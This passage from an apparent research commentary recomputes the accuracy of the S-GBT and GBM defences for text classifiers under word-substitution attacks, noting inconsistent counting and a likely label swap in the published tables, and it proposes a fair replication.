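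| Attack | S-GBT, as published | S-GBT, all reviews | GBM, if the published figures cover all reviews | GBM, all reviews, if the published figures cover only initially correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 86.1% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Genetic | 85.6% | 75.7% | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Particle swarm | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% | 75.5% |

If GBM's figures cover all reviews, S-GBT is slightly worse under every attack, and the published gains of 7.8 to 9.3 points disappear. If they cover only initially correct reviews, S-GBT gains six to seven points. Bouri and Saoud's released code may show which reviews they counted.

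The comparison with the older defences has the same problem. The results for those defences very probably cover all reviews. Yang and colleagues also describe a random sample, and their figures for interval training are fairly close to those Dong and colleagues obtained over all reviews. On that basis, S-GBT's 76.1% under PWWS and 75.7% under the genetic attack are about level with ASCC and roughly three points below FTML.

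For the convolutional network, GBM's accuracy under attack is higher than S-GBT's whichever way GBM's figures are counted. S-GBT's clean accuracy there was 79.4%, compared with GBM's 90.2%, so its accuracy over all reviews is about 64% under PWWS, 66% under the genetic attack and 73% under the particle swarm. Part of S-GBT's loss in accuracy might come from replacing the usual ReLU activation with tanh, since the method needs a smooth function.

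The S-GBT paper also gives inconsistent results for the BiLSTM under PWWS. Its main table lists 86.1%, but its study of different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ gives 82.0% as the BiLSTM's best result and 86.1% as the convolutional network's. Bouri and colleagues may have swapped the two labels in that study. The main table lists 80.3% for the convolutional network but credits it with a gain of 5.7 points over GBM's 76.3%, which would make it 82.0%. If the labels are right and the BiLSTM's figure is 82.0%, its accuracy over all reviews is about 72.5%.

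As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication of either method or a reply to either paper. A useful replication would train the same BiLSTM with GBM, S-GBT and FTML, attack the same 1,000 reviews with the same substitution sets, and count every review in the results.
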